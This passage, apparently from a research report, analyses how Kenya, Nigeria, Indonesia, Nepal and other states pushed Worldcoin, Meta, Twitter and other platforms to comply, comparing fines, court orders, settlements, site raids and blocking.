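Courts have greater powers and can punish anyone who ignores an enforcement notice with a fine of up to 5 million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. For offences without a specific penalty, the maximum is a fine of 3 million shillings, ten years in prison, or both, and the court can also order the forfeiture of any equipment used. The commissioner can search premises with a warrant but cannot arrest anyone. *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024) reports that the commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told members of parliament that she wanted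 "data police".

### Letters, 2022 to 2023

Tools for Humanity began collecting data in Kenya in 2021 as a test. Mureithi reports that the commissioner's office learned of it in 2022, when BuzzFeed asked about the project for a story. The correspondence that followed appears in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

On 23 June 2022 the office told the company to restrict its processing of Kenyans' data until 60 days had passed or it had provided a clear lawful basis, whichever was later. The company replied in July that it had stopped orb sign-ups. It refused to switch off its app or the portal its agents used, because it considered a 60-day delay disproportionate.

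On 5 September the office rejected several of the company's legal arguments. On 14 September the company's lawyers emailed to say it would go ahead with processing anyway. The 60 days had run out by then, which may be why the company felt free to resume, but it still had to show the office a lawful basis for the processing. On 15 September the office issued the German arm a registration certificate, valid for two years. The American company received one in April 2023.

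On 30 May 2023 the office told both companies to stop collecting iris and face data immediately and to prove within 14 days that people had given valid consent. The company replied on 16 June that facial images were not sensitive data, that its contract with users gave it a lawful basis, and that orb operators did not process data because they could not see it. It launched in Kenya five weeks later.

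The office had not yet used its strongest tool, the enforcement notice. Section 58 punishes only people who disobey such a notice, and neither letter seems to have been one. The Act gives recipients at least 21 days to act, whereas the May letter demanded an immediate stop. The office served its first formal notice on 6 September 2023, a month after scanning had ended. A judge later criticised the office's "laxity" and called its actions that September a poor attempt to cover up its negligence. The company's defiance is therefore evidence about how firms treat a weak regulator's letters, but not its strongest order.

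### The launch and the suspension

In late July 2023 large crowds queued in Nairobi to have their irises scanned. On 28 July the commissioner warned Kenyans to be careful, but the scanning continued. On 2 August the interior secretary, Kithure Kindiki, suspended the project until public agencies could certify that it posed no risk, according to Bloomberg News' *Kenya Suspends Eyeball-Scanning Crypto Project Worldcoin*. The ministry also threatened action against anyone who helped the project, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin faces setback in Kenya as operations halted*. Days later police raided the company's Nairobi warehouse and took away equipment.

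Scanning stopped at once, but the company gave a different reason. According to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023), the company said that tens of thousands of people had waited in line over three days, and that it had paused "out of an abundance of caution" to manage the crowds. It did not mention the ministry. In September Thomas Scott, its chief legal officer, told the High Court in an affidavit that the company had ceased all operations after the commissioner cancelled its registrations, which happened on 5 September. Neither account mentions the suspension or the raid.

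According to the court's record, on 14 August a judge barred the company from collecting more data or dealing in any way with the data it already held until the court had heard the commissioner's application. The same JURIST article says instead that the court ordered the company in August to destroy its data.

### Parliament, police and a near return

A parliamentary committee questioned Scott, chief executive Alex Blania and another executive. Its September 2023 report found that the company had broken several Kenyan laws and had carried on despite orders to stop. The committee recommended disabling the project's online platforms and blacklisting the internet addresses of related websites, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya*. Kenyans could still use the online services despite the suspension of all the project's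 activities, according to IAPP's *Parliament orders halt on Worldcoin's Kenya services*.

JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023) reports that the commissioner held the American and German companies responsible for breaking the data protection law. The project's operations had passed to the Worldcoin Foundation, a Cayman Islands body that had never completed registration in Kenya.

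The government's resistance then faded. In December 2023, officials told a Kenyan broadcaster that they had agreed to let the project resume under new guidelines, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya drops probe into Worldcoin after 2023 suspension*. In June 2024, the police closed their investigation with the agreement of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and advised the company to register its business and obtain licences. Scott said that sign-ups would resume soon, according to Nation's *Kenya drops probe into Worldcoin project, firm to resume operations ‘soon’*. A case brought by five civil society groups was still before the High Court.

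### The order to delete

In *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024), the High Court of Kenya granted the commissioner's request for an order to preserve Worldcoin's data as evidence. The data had left Kenya long before the January 2024 order. The judge recorded the company's account that the iris codes were in the United States and the face and iris images were in Italy or South Africa. He also said he had no reason to doubt the company's promise never to sell the data.

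The civil society groups, led by the Katiba Institute, wanted the data destroyed. The company argued that the groups had no right to sue and should have gone to the commissioner first. It also said that it had submitted an impact assessment in June 2022, that people had taken part voluntarily, and that the orb needed no approval from the Communications Authority, Kenya's telecoms regulator.

On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled against the company on all of these points. She found that the promise of tokens undermined people's consent, and that agents had often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. The commissioner had also objected that a single consent form covered several purposes, including training AI models on iris images. The High Court of Kenya made three orders:

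- it barred further collection without an adequate impact assessment, or on the strength of consent obtained with cryptocurrency;
- it quashed the original decision to collect the data;
- it gave the company seven days to erase the biometric data permanently, under the commissioner's supervision.

The court imposed no fine, and each side paid its own costs.

The commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. According to the notice, quoted in Kagonye's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (2026), the company had deleted "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". The office also said the company had fully complied with the government's directives (Capital Business, *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data*, 2026). The Katiba Institute welcomed the result and credited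 the office with ensuring compliance.

It is unclear when the company deleted the data or how a small office in Nairobi checked servers abroad. The order did not mention any AI model that the company had already trained on the images. Still, deleting the data was a real concession that the commissioner's fine cannot explain. The company had an obvious reason to obey, since the ruling lets it return if it carries out a proper assessment, registers all the bodies involved and stops buying consent with tokens. It had also faced a similar demand in December 2024, when Bavaria's regulator ordered it to give users a proper way to delete their data.

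### Six more regulators

Kenya's suspension was among the first of many. The last column of the table gives the latest known position. Outside Kenya, this dates from 2024 or 2025 and may have changed.

| Place | Order | Power behind it | Company's response | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Suspension, August 2023; deletion, May 2025 | Interior ministry and police; High Court | Stopped scanning; deleted the data | Deletion confirmed, January 2026 |
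| Hong Kong | Stop scanning, May 2024 | Enforcement notice, after searches under warrant | Stopped | No return known |
| Brazil | Stop paying for scans, January 2025 | Binding order, later backed by a daily fine | Appealed, lost, then paused all scanning | Ban upheld, March 2025 |
| Indonesia | Registration suspended, May 2025 | Ministry that can block websites | Paused, and called the pause voluntary | Suspended, mid-2025 |
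| Philippines | Stop processing, announced October 2025 | Order from the data protection authority; small fines | Unclear | Order in force, October 2025 |
| Colombia | Close permanently and delete data, October 2025 | Legal power to close operations that use sensitive data | Disputed the decision | Open to appeal, late 2025 |
| Thailand | Stop scanning and delete data of 1.2 million people, November 2025 | Data protection committee, after a police raid | Reportedly paused, and said it had obeyed the law | Deletion unconfirmed, late 2025 |

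In Hong Kong, the privacy commissioner's staff made ten undercover visits to six scanning sites, then entered them with warrants in January 2024. They found that the project had scanned 8,302 people and could keep the images for up to ten years to train AI. Ignoring the commissioner's notice would have risked only the same trivial court fine that LinkedIn faced. But the commissioner knew where the orbs were and had shown that the office could get warrants to enter the sites.

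Brazil's authority allowed the scans but banned paying people for them, because it believed money could distort a person's consent, especially if the person was in need. When the authority rejected the company's appeal in February 2025, the company paused all scanning in Brazil, which went further than the order required. It may have concluded that too few people would come without the tokens. The following month the authority set a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) for each day of payments if the company resumed them.

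In Thailand, police and the securities regulator raided a scanning site in October 2025 and made arrests over unlicensed cryptocurrency dealing. The data protection order came a month later.

### What made the company stop

The size of the fine explains little about where the company stopped scanning. It stopped in Kenya, where the commissioner is not known to have fined it. Its largest known fine came from South Korea, whose regulator imposed about 1.1 billion won (830,000 dollars) in September 2024 and told it to improve its consent and deletion procedures. The company kept scanning there. This did not defy the regulator, which had not ordered it to stop, but it shows that the fine alone did not make the business unattractive.

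Kenya is the cleanest comparison because the company, the law and the maximum fine stayed the same. The company partly obeyed the commissioner's 2022 letter for a few weeks. It answered the May 2023 letter with legal arguments and then launched. When the interior ministry intervened, the company stopped scanning at once. Publicity also grew that week, so concern for its reputation may have contributed. However, the company had kept expanding after BuzzFeed and *MIT Technology Review* published long critical investigations of the project in April 2022.

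A state can also control scanning more easily than a website, because the company must import orbs, rent space, and hire local agents, whom it pays for each person they enrol. The authorities can regulate each of these without relying on data protection law. Kenya's High Court found that the company had used the orb without the approval required for communications equipment, even though the Communications Authority had said that it knew nothing of the project before the suspension and had no jurisdiction over cryptocurrency.

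Worldcoin is probably most vulnerable to regulators through its local agents. Two Kenyan marketing firms that had worked for the project, Sense Marketing and Platinum De Plus, ended up in court, where both denied collecting any personal data. The police can find local contractors' offices and staff, and the ministry had threatened everyone who helped the project. If the contractors stop work, the orbs go unused, even if executives in San Francisco want to continue.

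The app and the other online services, which needed no premises in Kenya, carried on despite the 2022 letter and the 2023 suspension.

The inequality from the first section helps explain why closing a site works differently from fining the company. A fine adds to the cost of refusing to comply, while police who close a scanning site remove the benefit, because the company loses the sign-ups whether it obeys or not. Suppose a year of scanning in a country is worth 5 million dollars to the company and the largest fine is 35,000 dollars. If the fine is the only penalty, the company gains 4,965,000 dollars by carrying on. If the police will close every site within a week, it earns less than 100,000 dollars (5 million ÷ 52) by carrying on, must still pay the fine, and may have its agents arrested and its orbs seized.

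The company paused in both Indonesia, with about 280 million people, and Hong Kong, with 7.5 million, so market size did not determine whether it stopped. Size may have influenced how hard it fought. It appealed in Brazil, where it had scanned several hundred thousand people, but is not known to have appealed in Hong Kong, where it had scanned far fewer. When Spain's regulator ordered it to stop in March 2024, it asked a court to suspend the order and stayed closed after the court refused. Spain could also impose fines on the European scale, so the effect of the market's value cannot be separated from the threat of a fine in that case.

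The precedent explanation fits the company's words better than its actions. The company called its pauses in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia temporary or voluntary, conceding nothing that another regulator could cite. But a company trying to avoid rulings would have settled the question of payment early. Kenya's authorities said in August 2023 that paying for scans bordered on inducement, and Brazil, Kenya's High Court and the Philippines all later ruled against the practice. The company let these decisions accumulate, probably because ending token payments everywhere would have hurt it more than losing a few countries.

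Tools for Humanity has consistently said that it follows the law. It told Mureithi that it "remains committed to addressing questions raised by the Government of Kenya" and to demonstrating compliance. The Kenyan record supports this only from August 2023, when the company stopped scanning. It went on to take part in the court cases and eventually deleted the data. Before August 2023, it had told the regulator in writing that it would disregard an instruction.

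These cases may overstate how well physical leverage works, because in each one an authority acted and made its order public. The leverage also depends on the company needing the orb. If it could verify people well enough through their own phone cameras, it would need no sites, imported machines or local agents, and Kenya's commissioner would have to rely on letters and small fines unless another agency agreed to block the service.

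## Nigeria: Meta's fines and the Twitter ban

Nigeria has the powers that Uganda, Hong Kong and Kenya's data protection commissioner lack. In 2024 and 2025 three Nigerian agencies demanded about $290 million from Meta, and in 2021 the government blocked Twitter for seven months. If large fines and a past ban were enough to make platforms obey, Nigeria should have won more from them than the other three did.

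### The consumer commission's case

In May 2021 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy, which Brazil was also contesting at the time. Nigeria's data protection authority joined the investigation, which the FCCPC says took 38 months.

The consumer commission treated the policy as an abuse of market power as well as a breach of privacy rules. *What Nigeria's Challenge to WhatsApp's Data Policy Means for Global Majority Countries* (Obia, 2025) reports that the commission found WhatsApp had taken users' data without consent, used its dominance to make them accept sharing with Meta's other companies, and treated Nigerians worse than Europeans. The last finding was easy to support because WhatsApp rewrote its policy only for Europe and Britain after the Irish fine of 2021, and Nigerians were still on the January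 2021 text in mid-2025.

*Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), a commentary by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, reports that Meta tried to reach a deal in April 2024 but the commission judged its proposals inadequate. In July the commission ordered Meta to pay 220 million dollars, plus 35,000 dollars for the investigation. Meta earned 220 million dollars in under twelve hours, on average, in 2024, but the fine is more than 30,000 times what a Ugandan court could charge WhatsApp for a year of disobedience.

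Meta argued that the commission could not fine a company unless it had first been convicted of a crime. That rule would have left Nigeria's regulator as dependent on the courts as Hong Kong's. According to Nairametrics, the commission's lawyer replied that the central bank fines banks without proving a crime.

On 25 April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which hears appeals against the commission, upheld the fine. It struck out only one of the commission's orders, for lack of a legal basis, according to Pulse Nigeria (2025). Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal* lists what Meta still had to do, including:

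- give Nigerian users back control over how it shares their data;
- propose a new data policy within ten days and publish it;
- stop sharing Nigerians' data with Facebook and third parties, and return to the arrangements of 2016;
- obtain explicit consent before linking WhatsApp data to Facebook again;
- pay the fine within 60 days.

The reference to 2016 is puzzling because WhatsApp began giving user data to Facebook that year. Read literally, the order might have left some of the sharing in place. Even so, these orders went much further than anything Uganda asked for.

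The 60 days ran out in June 2025. Two months later, neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the commission. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a final agreement, a payment or a new WhatsApp policy for Nigerians.

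### The data commission trades in its orders

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission opened a second investigation in September 2023, into advertising on all of Meta's platforms, after a petition from a civil society group. Nigeria's 2023 data protection act lets the commission fine a major company up to 2 per cent of its previous year's revenue. In February 2025 the commission demanded 32.8 million dollars, which it called a remedial fee, and issued eight corrective orders.

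Meta asked the Federal High Court in Abuja to suspend the orders. The judge refused to do so before hearing both sides, so on 19 March Meta sued to quash them, saying the commission had denied it a fair hearing. The commission replied that the suit was incompetent and that the court had no jurisdiction.

The judge was due to rule on 3 October 2025, but Meta's lawyer asked for a delay, telling the court that the parties "are afraid" a ruling would upset their settlement talks (Channels TV, 2025). The parties signed a settlement on 30 October, and the judge entered it as a court judgment on 3 November.

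Neither side published the terms, but PPC Land quoted many of them from court documents before the end of the year. In April 2026 the newspaper Premium Times, working from certified copies, compared them with the original orders. This table is based on its account, which allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

| Original order, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
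|---|---|
| Obtain express consent for all behavioural advertising, which targets people by what they do online | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Send no data abroad without the commission's approval | Have safeguards for transfers abroad |
| Assess how Meta's algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the act's ordinary requirements for impact assessments |
| Stop collecting data about people who do not use Meta's services | No specific term |
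| Tell users about expert opinion on the risks of profiling | No such term |
| Add an icon linking to videos about harmful data processing | No such term |
| Give Nigerians opportunities similar to those of users in Europe and the US | No such term |
| Pay 32.8 million dollars | No fine; Meta pays the commission's lawyers |

Meta admitted no liability or wrongdoing. The commission set its orders aside and agreed not to bring new proceedings over the same matters, although it can still act on later breaches. Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its data protection measures. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the act already required everything Meta had promised. The promises now have the force of a contract and a court judgment, which could help the commission if Meta broke them, but a judge would find it hard to decide whether Meta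 had used its best endeavours.

Accounts differ on what Meta paid. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta had paid the full 32.8 million dollars, but the certified terms do not mention that payment. The lawyer Olumide Babalola also read the terms and found no payment of any kind. Babalola concluded that the commission had no official way left to collect the fine and could do so only through an undisclosed informal arrangement, if one existed.

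The commission's spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, told BusinessDay that the commission had reduced the fine, that Meta had paid part of it to the government, and that joint projects made up the rest, but he did not give the amount. The projects, at least, are visible. Privacy campaigns ran on Facebook in early 2026, and the commission and Meta have worked on translating the act into Nigerian languages. In June the commission launched a two-year programme of awareness and training with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Meta may have made a payment outside the settlement, but until the commission publishes a figure or a receipt, the certified text is better evidence than the spokesperson's statement.

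### What the fines bought

A third agency, the advertising regulator, had demanded 60 billion naira for adverts it had not approved. In June 2026 a Lagos court struck down the penalty, ruling that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*.

| Agency | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
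|---|---|---|
| Consumer commission | $220 million | Upheld by the tribunal; settlement talks reported; no known payment |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira (about $37.5 million) | Struck down by a court |
| Data commission | $32.8 million | Withdrawn; the commission says Meta paid an undisclosed part |

So Nigeria has gained little money and even fewer changes to the product. In April 2026 Ndatse said he saw no strong evidence that Meta treated Nigerians' data differently, and no privacy policy or consent screen made for Nigeria. Uganda, whose fines are tiny, did get its own WhatsApp privacy notice.

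The comparison is unfair to Nigeria in one respect, because Uganda asked for documents while Nigeria asked Meta to change how it earns money. Meta does not publish its Nigerian revenue. Suppose it earns 4 dollars a year from each of its 51.2 million Facebook users there, or about 205 million dollars. If the data commission's consent order led 60 per cent of these users to refuse behavioural advertising, and Meta earned half as much from those who refused, it would lose about 61 million dollars a year (205 × 0.6 × 0.5). On these numbers, the order would cost Meta almost twice as much as the fine in the first year, and the losses would continue after that.

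That would explain why Meta fought the orders as well as the fine. A larger F in the inequality should favour compliance, but Nigeria's agencies raised c at the same time. A large fine also makes it more worthwhile to litigate, as Heyes's models of contested enforcement predict, and litigation lowers p, the chance that the company ever pays.

Large fines have worked better elsewhere. WhatsApp changed its European policy after the Irish fine, even though it contested that fine too. The European Union backed Ireland's orders, and few companies would expect Ireland to withdraw them in a private deal. Meta had reason to think Nigeria might. Compliance seems to depend on whether the company expects the order to last, and Nigeria's data commission gave up its orders within nine months.

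### Does settling show fear of precedent?

In its settlement with the data commission, Meta seems to have acted like one of Galanter's repeat players. It avoided a court ruling, admitted nothing and did not publish the terms. The strongest sign is that it had the orders set aside, because a company that cared only about money could have settled for a smaller fine. The commission's final order contained 58 pages of findings on consent, profiling and transfers abroad. Regulators in neighbouring countries can still read these findings, but can no longer cite them as a decision in force.

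Meta may have had other reasons to settle. The ruling it wanted to postpone would have dealt with the commission's objection to the lawsuit and a request to amend the suit, but probably not with whether Meta's advertising was lawful. If the judge had dismissed the suit, Meta would have faced eight costly orders that it could no longer easily challenge, which is reason enough to settle even for a company that operates in only one country.

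The commission had its own reasons to settle. Meta was accusing it of an unfair hearing, and eight months later the advertising regulator lost on that ground. Dosekun also said the commission wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". By settling, it avoided a possible defeat in court, had its legal bills paid and gained a partner for its campaigns. Either side's fear of losing would have been enough to produce the settlement.

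Meta's conduct towards the consumer commission is also mixed evidence that it fears precedent. It offered a deal in April 2024, before any finding, which is when a company that feared a precedent would want one. But once the commission had ruled, Meta appealed and lost, which gave other African regulators a better precedent than the original decision. It is now negotiating after most of that damage has been done. The terms may help to show its motive, which is more likely to be precedent if Meta pays a large part of the 220 million dollars in return for a withdrawal of the findings, and money if it accepts the findings and bargains over the amount.

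Settling with a regulator also does not bind private claimants. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled for an advocacy group and five individuals who had objected to behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made profiling a contractual necessity, and found that Meta had sent the claimants' data abroad unlawfully. These findings are close to those the data commission had agreed to set aside eleven months earlier. Babalola, who criticised the settlement, is a trustee of the advocacy group and appeared as its lawyer.

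The claimants had asked for 200 million dollars and received 100,000. Meta also had eight weeks, until 20 November, to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations comply with the act. No published report says whether it has done so, and it can appeal. *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo* (Agbo, 2026) reports that, in the same month as the award, a court in Imo State dismissed another claimant's suit because she had not proved that Meta violated her privacy. If Meta settled to keep a Nigerian court from ruling on its advertising, the settlement delayed a ruling by less than a year.

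### The Twitter ban

Nigeria has also blocked a platform. On 2 June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists in the south-east with a reminder of the civil war. Two days later the government announced it was suspending the service, and the telecoms regulator told network operators to cut it off. The attorney general threatened to prosecute people who got round the block. Relations were already poor because in April Twitter had chosen Ghana for its first African office.

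The government restored access to Twitter on 13 January 2022, after 222 days. Its technology agency announced that the company had accepted six conditions, which only the government has described. In April 2026 Premium Times wrote that the deal was still secret, although a Lagos court had ordered its publication in 2024 at the request of SERAP, a Nigerian campaign group.

| Condition, as the government announced it | What followed |
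|---|---|
| Set up a Nigerian legal entity in the first quarter of 2022 | Twitter never opened the promised office |
| Appoint a representative for Nigeria | No public appointment known |
| Pay the taxes due under Nigerian law | No published evidence either way |
| Give officials access to Twitter's portals for government and police requests | Announced, but not independently confirmed |
| Respect Nigeria's laws, culture and history | Too vague to check |
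| Help to draw up a code of conduct | The government issued a code for all platforms in 2022 |

The local office requirement mattered most, since an office would have given the government staff to summon and assets to seize. Worldcoin's local agents made it vulnerable in Kenya in much the same way. Twitter had already missed the deadline by six months when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The company then dismissed nearly all its African staff, including those in Ghana, so a Nigerian office was by then very unlikely. According to Obia, Twitter suffered no consequences for ignoring the condition.

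The usual estimate of what the ban cost Nigeria, about $6 million a day or $1.3 billion in total, comes from a calculator run by NetBlocks, a London group that monitors internet shutdowns. Top10VPN, a website that reviews software for getting round blocks, used a similar method to estimate the cost for 2021 alone at about $1.5 billion. These figures are calculated from the size of the country's economy and the share of it that depends on the internet, not from measured losses, so they take little account of people who used a VPN or moved to Instagram.

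The loss estimates also look too high. Estimates of Twitter's Nigerian users at the time ranged from about 3 million, based on the company's advertising data, to nearly 40 million, based on an opinion poll. A loss of 1.3 billion dollars would be roughly 33 to 430 dollars per user, in a country where average income was about 2,000 dollars a year.

Twitter probably lost little. If it earned 5 dollars a year from each of 3 million users, the ban cost it about 9 million dollars. Even if the NetBlocks figure is ten times too high, Nigeria lost more than ten times as much as Twitter.

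This weakens the market-access explanation as it applies to Nigeria. The block got Twitter to negotiate, and some of the promises may have been real. But blocking a service gives a state leverage only while the block lasts. Once the government restored access, it could enforce the office condition only by blocking Twitter again, which became harder in July 2022, when the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that the ban had been unlawful. A company that expects this can promise almost anything to get back online. Kenya had more lasting control over Worldcoin because the company needed premises for every new scan.

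### Threats to leave

In court papers that became public at the start of May 2025, Meta said it might be "forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to reduce the risk of enforcement, Dawn reported. The BBC, which had seen the papers, wrote that Meta's main concern was the data commission, particularly its demand that Meta get approval before sending any personal data out of Nigeria. Meta called this demand unfeasible.

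The consumer commission called the warning a calculated attempt to turn the public against it, and said that leaving would not cancel Meta's liabilities. It also complained that Meta had paid fines in Texas and Europe and "never resorted to the blackmail of threatening to exit", according to Technology Times. But Meta had given a similar warning in Europe three years earlier. Technology companies have often made such threats.

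| Company and place | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Australia, 2021 | Withdraw its search engine over a law on paying news publishers | Stayed and signed deals with publishers |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Remove news over the same law | Removed news for about a week, until the government amended the bill |
| Meta, European Union, 2022 | Possibly stop offering Facebook and Instagram if it could not send data to the US | Stayed; a new agreement on transfers followed in 2023 |
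| Meta, Canada, 2023 | Remove news over a similar law | Removed news that August |
| WhatsApp, India, 2024 | Leave if forced to break its encryption | Stayed |
| Meta, Nigeria, 2025 | Possibly shut down Facebook and Instagram | Stayed; the data commission withdrew its orders |

In these cases the companies removed a feature they could do without and kept the service that earned the money, as Meta did when it withdrew its AI tools from Brazil in 2024. A threat to remove a whole service is therefore hard to believe, especially over a one-off fine. If Meta earns 205 million dollars a year from Nigeria, it would lose more in two years of absence than all three agencies together had demanded.

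Unlike a fine, a permanent order to get official approval before moving data between servers forces a company to rebuild its systems or stop operating, and other countries might copy the rule. Meta's threat makes more sense as a response to that order than to the fines, and the order was later left out of the settlement. No document shows that the threat was the reason. The consumer commission, which faced the same threat, did not publicly withdraw its orders, but a year later it was reportedly negotiating.

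The threat also shows that Meta thought Nigeria needed the company more than the reverse. Facebook had about 51 million users in Nigeria, and many small traders sell through it and Instagram, so a shutdown would have hurt voters immediately, while Nigeria accounts for a very small part of Meta's income. Obia thinks leaving would have hurt Meta severely too, since Nigeria is a major market and the company would have had to make concessions to return. The government had also shown in 2021 that it would tolerate losing a platform for months, when it blocked Twitter over an insult to the president. But it chose the timing of that ban itself, and Twitter had far fewer users than Facebook. No official is known to have threatened to block Facebook over either fine.

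## Indonesia and Nepal: registration on pain of being blocked

Nigeria relied on fines against Meta, but Indonesia and Nepal told foreign platforms to register with the communications ministry or be blocked. Most of the largest platforms registered in Indonesia in July 2022, and the ministry blocked eight services that had not. Nepal blocked 26 platforms in September 2025 and lifted the block five days later, after 19 people had died in protests. The prime minister resigned the next day.

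These rules go beyond data protection. They apply to platforms in general and deal mostly with online content and government access to information. A company that did not register risked almost nothing except being blocked, so the rules are the closest thing to a test of the market-access explanation on its own.

### What Indonesia asked for

Indonesia's communications ministry, then known as Kominfo, issued Ministerial Regulation 5 in November 2020. According to ARTICLE 19's *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021), the regulation covers social media, search engines, online shops, games and communications services available in Indonesia, including foreign ones.

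To register in Indonesia, a company must agree to give the authorities access to its systems and data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia*. PC Gamer's *Indonesia has blocked Steam, Epic Games, PayPal, and more* reports that officials can also make platforms remove content that is unlawful or "disturbs public order", sometimes within four hours.

The minister, Johnny G. Plate, said registration would protect Indonesians' personal data and the country's digital sovereignty, according to AsiaGlobal Online. Human Rights Watch called the regulation "a tool for censorship" and warned that it threatened users' privacy. A coalition of campaign groups asked Plate to repeal the regulation in May 2021 and again in July 2022 (EFF, *Joint statement and open letter*, 2022). The companies' trade group, the Asia Internet Coalition, which had also opposed Hong Kong's doxxing law, called the content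 provisions worrisome in *AIC Submits Comments and Recommendations on Kominfo’s Ministerial Regulation No. 5/2020*.

### Registering at the last minute

The ministry first set a deadline of 24 May 2021, but that day it announced a six-month postponement, according to ARTICLE 19. It later set the deadline for 20 July 2022. On 21 July an official told journalists that Google had submitted its details just before the press conference, according to Tempo (2022). Google had registered only YouTube, its search engine, its app store and Google Maps. By then 207 foreign operators were on the register. Facebook, Twitter, Apple and Netflix also registered, according to Eastern Mirror's *Indonesia blocks Steam, Epic Games, PayPal and more*.

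On 22 July the ministry wrote to the companies that had not yet registered and gave them about another week. Game World Observer reports the final deadline as 27 July, and Eastern Mirror as 29 July. On 30 July the ministry blocked eight services, which Indonesia Expat's *Steam, Epic Games, PayPal blocked in Indonesia* lists as Yahoo, PayPal, the advertising marketplace Xandr, the game shops Steam, Epic Games and Origin, and the games Dota and Counter-Strike.

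Angry users made "BlokirKominfo" (block Kominfo) trend on social media. The ministry reopened PayPal for five days so that people could withdraw their money. Steam, Dota, Counter-Strike and Yahoo registered and came back on about 2 August, after being blocked for roughly three days. The International Commission of Jurists (2023) later submitted a brief in a lawsuit that individuals and campaign groups had brought against the minister over the eight blocks.

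Registration was a formality at first, with no reported changes to the products, but it gave the state leverage over the companies that it could use later. In October 2025 the ministry suspended TikTok's registration because the company had not handed over all the data the ministry wanted about live streams during protests that August. TikTok supplied figures on traffic and earnings, and the ministry lifted the suspension the next day. Indonesians could use the app throughout. The critics had been right to worry about data access, although the known request was for figures about the service, not private messages.

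### Nepal's directive

Nepal's government banned TikTok, which had about 2.2 million users there, on 13 November 2023, saying that the app disrupted social harmony. Two weeks later it published a directive on social media that gave platforms three months to register, according to Pradhan Law's *Social Media Management Directive 2080 (2023 A.D.)* (2023).

A registered platform had to have an office or a contact person in Nepal, and one with more than 100,000 users also needed a grievance officer. It had to remove unlawful content within 24 hours of an official request. In a letter to the minister, *Industry Request for Moratorium on the Registration of Social Media Platforms* (2024), the Asia Internet Coalition objected that the directive left many of its ten categories of unlawful content undefined and let officials request removals without giving reasons or notifying the user. The coalition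 also feared that registering would weaken its members' argument that Nepali courts had no jurisdiction over them. Google made much the same jurisdictional argument in Uganda a year later.

The highest fine that might apply was 100,000 rupees, about 750 dollars, or up to three years in prison. In its letter, the coalition told the minister that neither was practically enforceable against a company with no presence in Nepal, so the government would probably slow platforms down or block them. The companies' own representatives thus thought that blocking was the only threat that mattered, and they still asked for a moratorium on registration.

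Nepal lifted its nine-month ban on TikTok in August 2024 after the company's South Asia division promised to follow the country's rules (Thapa, 2025, *Demystifying digital services tax*). TikTok then registered, as did the Japanese-owned messaging app Viber.

Meta resisted registering in Nepal. The ministry's deadline of 20 April 2025 brought the company to a meeting with the minister, Prithvi Subba Gurung, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal pushes Meta to register amid tougher social media rules* (2025). Meta gave what the ministry's spokesperson called a vague, diplomatic answer, and Gurung then threatened to block its platforms within seven days. After that deadline also passed, the spokesperson told Ray (2025), in *Meta ignores deadline. Nepal undecided*, that social media "cannot be directly banned or shut down" and that an expert was studying the matter.

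The police wanted registration for practical reasons. A spokesperson for their cyber bureau told Ray that Meta helped with investigations, but many cases stalled while officers waited for its replies. He thought registration would not be enough without faster cooperation and access to suspects' details.

### Five days in September

Two events in August 2025 made it harder for the government to let another deadline lapse. On 17 August the Supreme Court ruled that platforms must register before operating in Nepal, according to CPJ's *Nepal orders ban on major social media platforms* (2025). Khabarhub's *Can Nepal really ban social media platforms that ignore its laws* reports that Gurung told the upper house of parliament that Meta had refused to follow Nepali law because it saw the country as weak. Meta is not known to have confirmed this.

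On 28 August the ministry gave platforms seven days to register. On 4 September it ordered the telecoms regulator to block 26 of them, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X, LinkedIn and Signal. Internet Society's *Content blocking in Nepal* lists TikTok, Viber, Nimbuzz, WeTalk and Poppo Live as the only platforms that had registered. Telegram, which Nepal had blocked in July, was in the process of registering.

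Companies that had ignored the ministry for months responded quickly to the block. A Meta employee in Singapore asked for a list of the registration documents that same evening, according to Setopati. X and Hamro Patro, a Nepali calendar app, contacted the ministry the next day to begin registering, according to Freedom Forum's *Nepal government decides to shut down two dozen social media*. Meta's enquiry did not commit it to registering, and the ministry did not count it as official.

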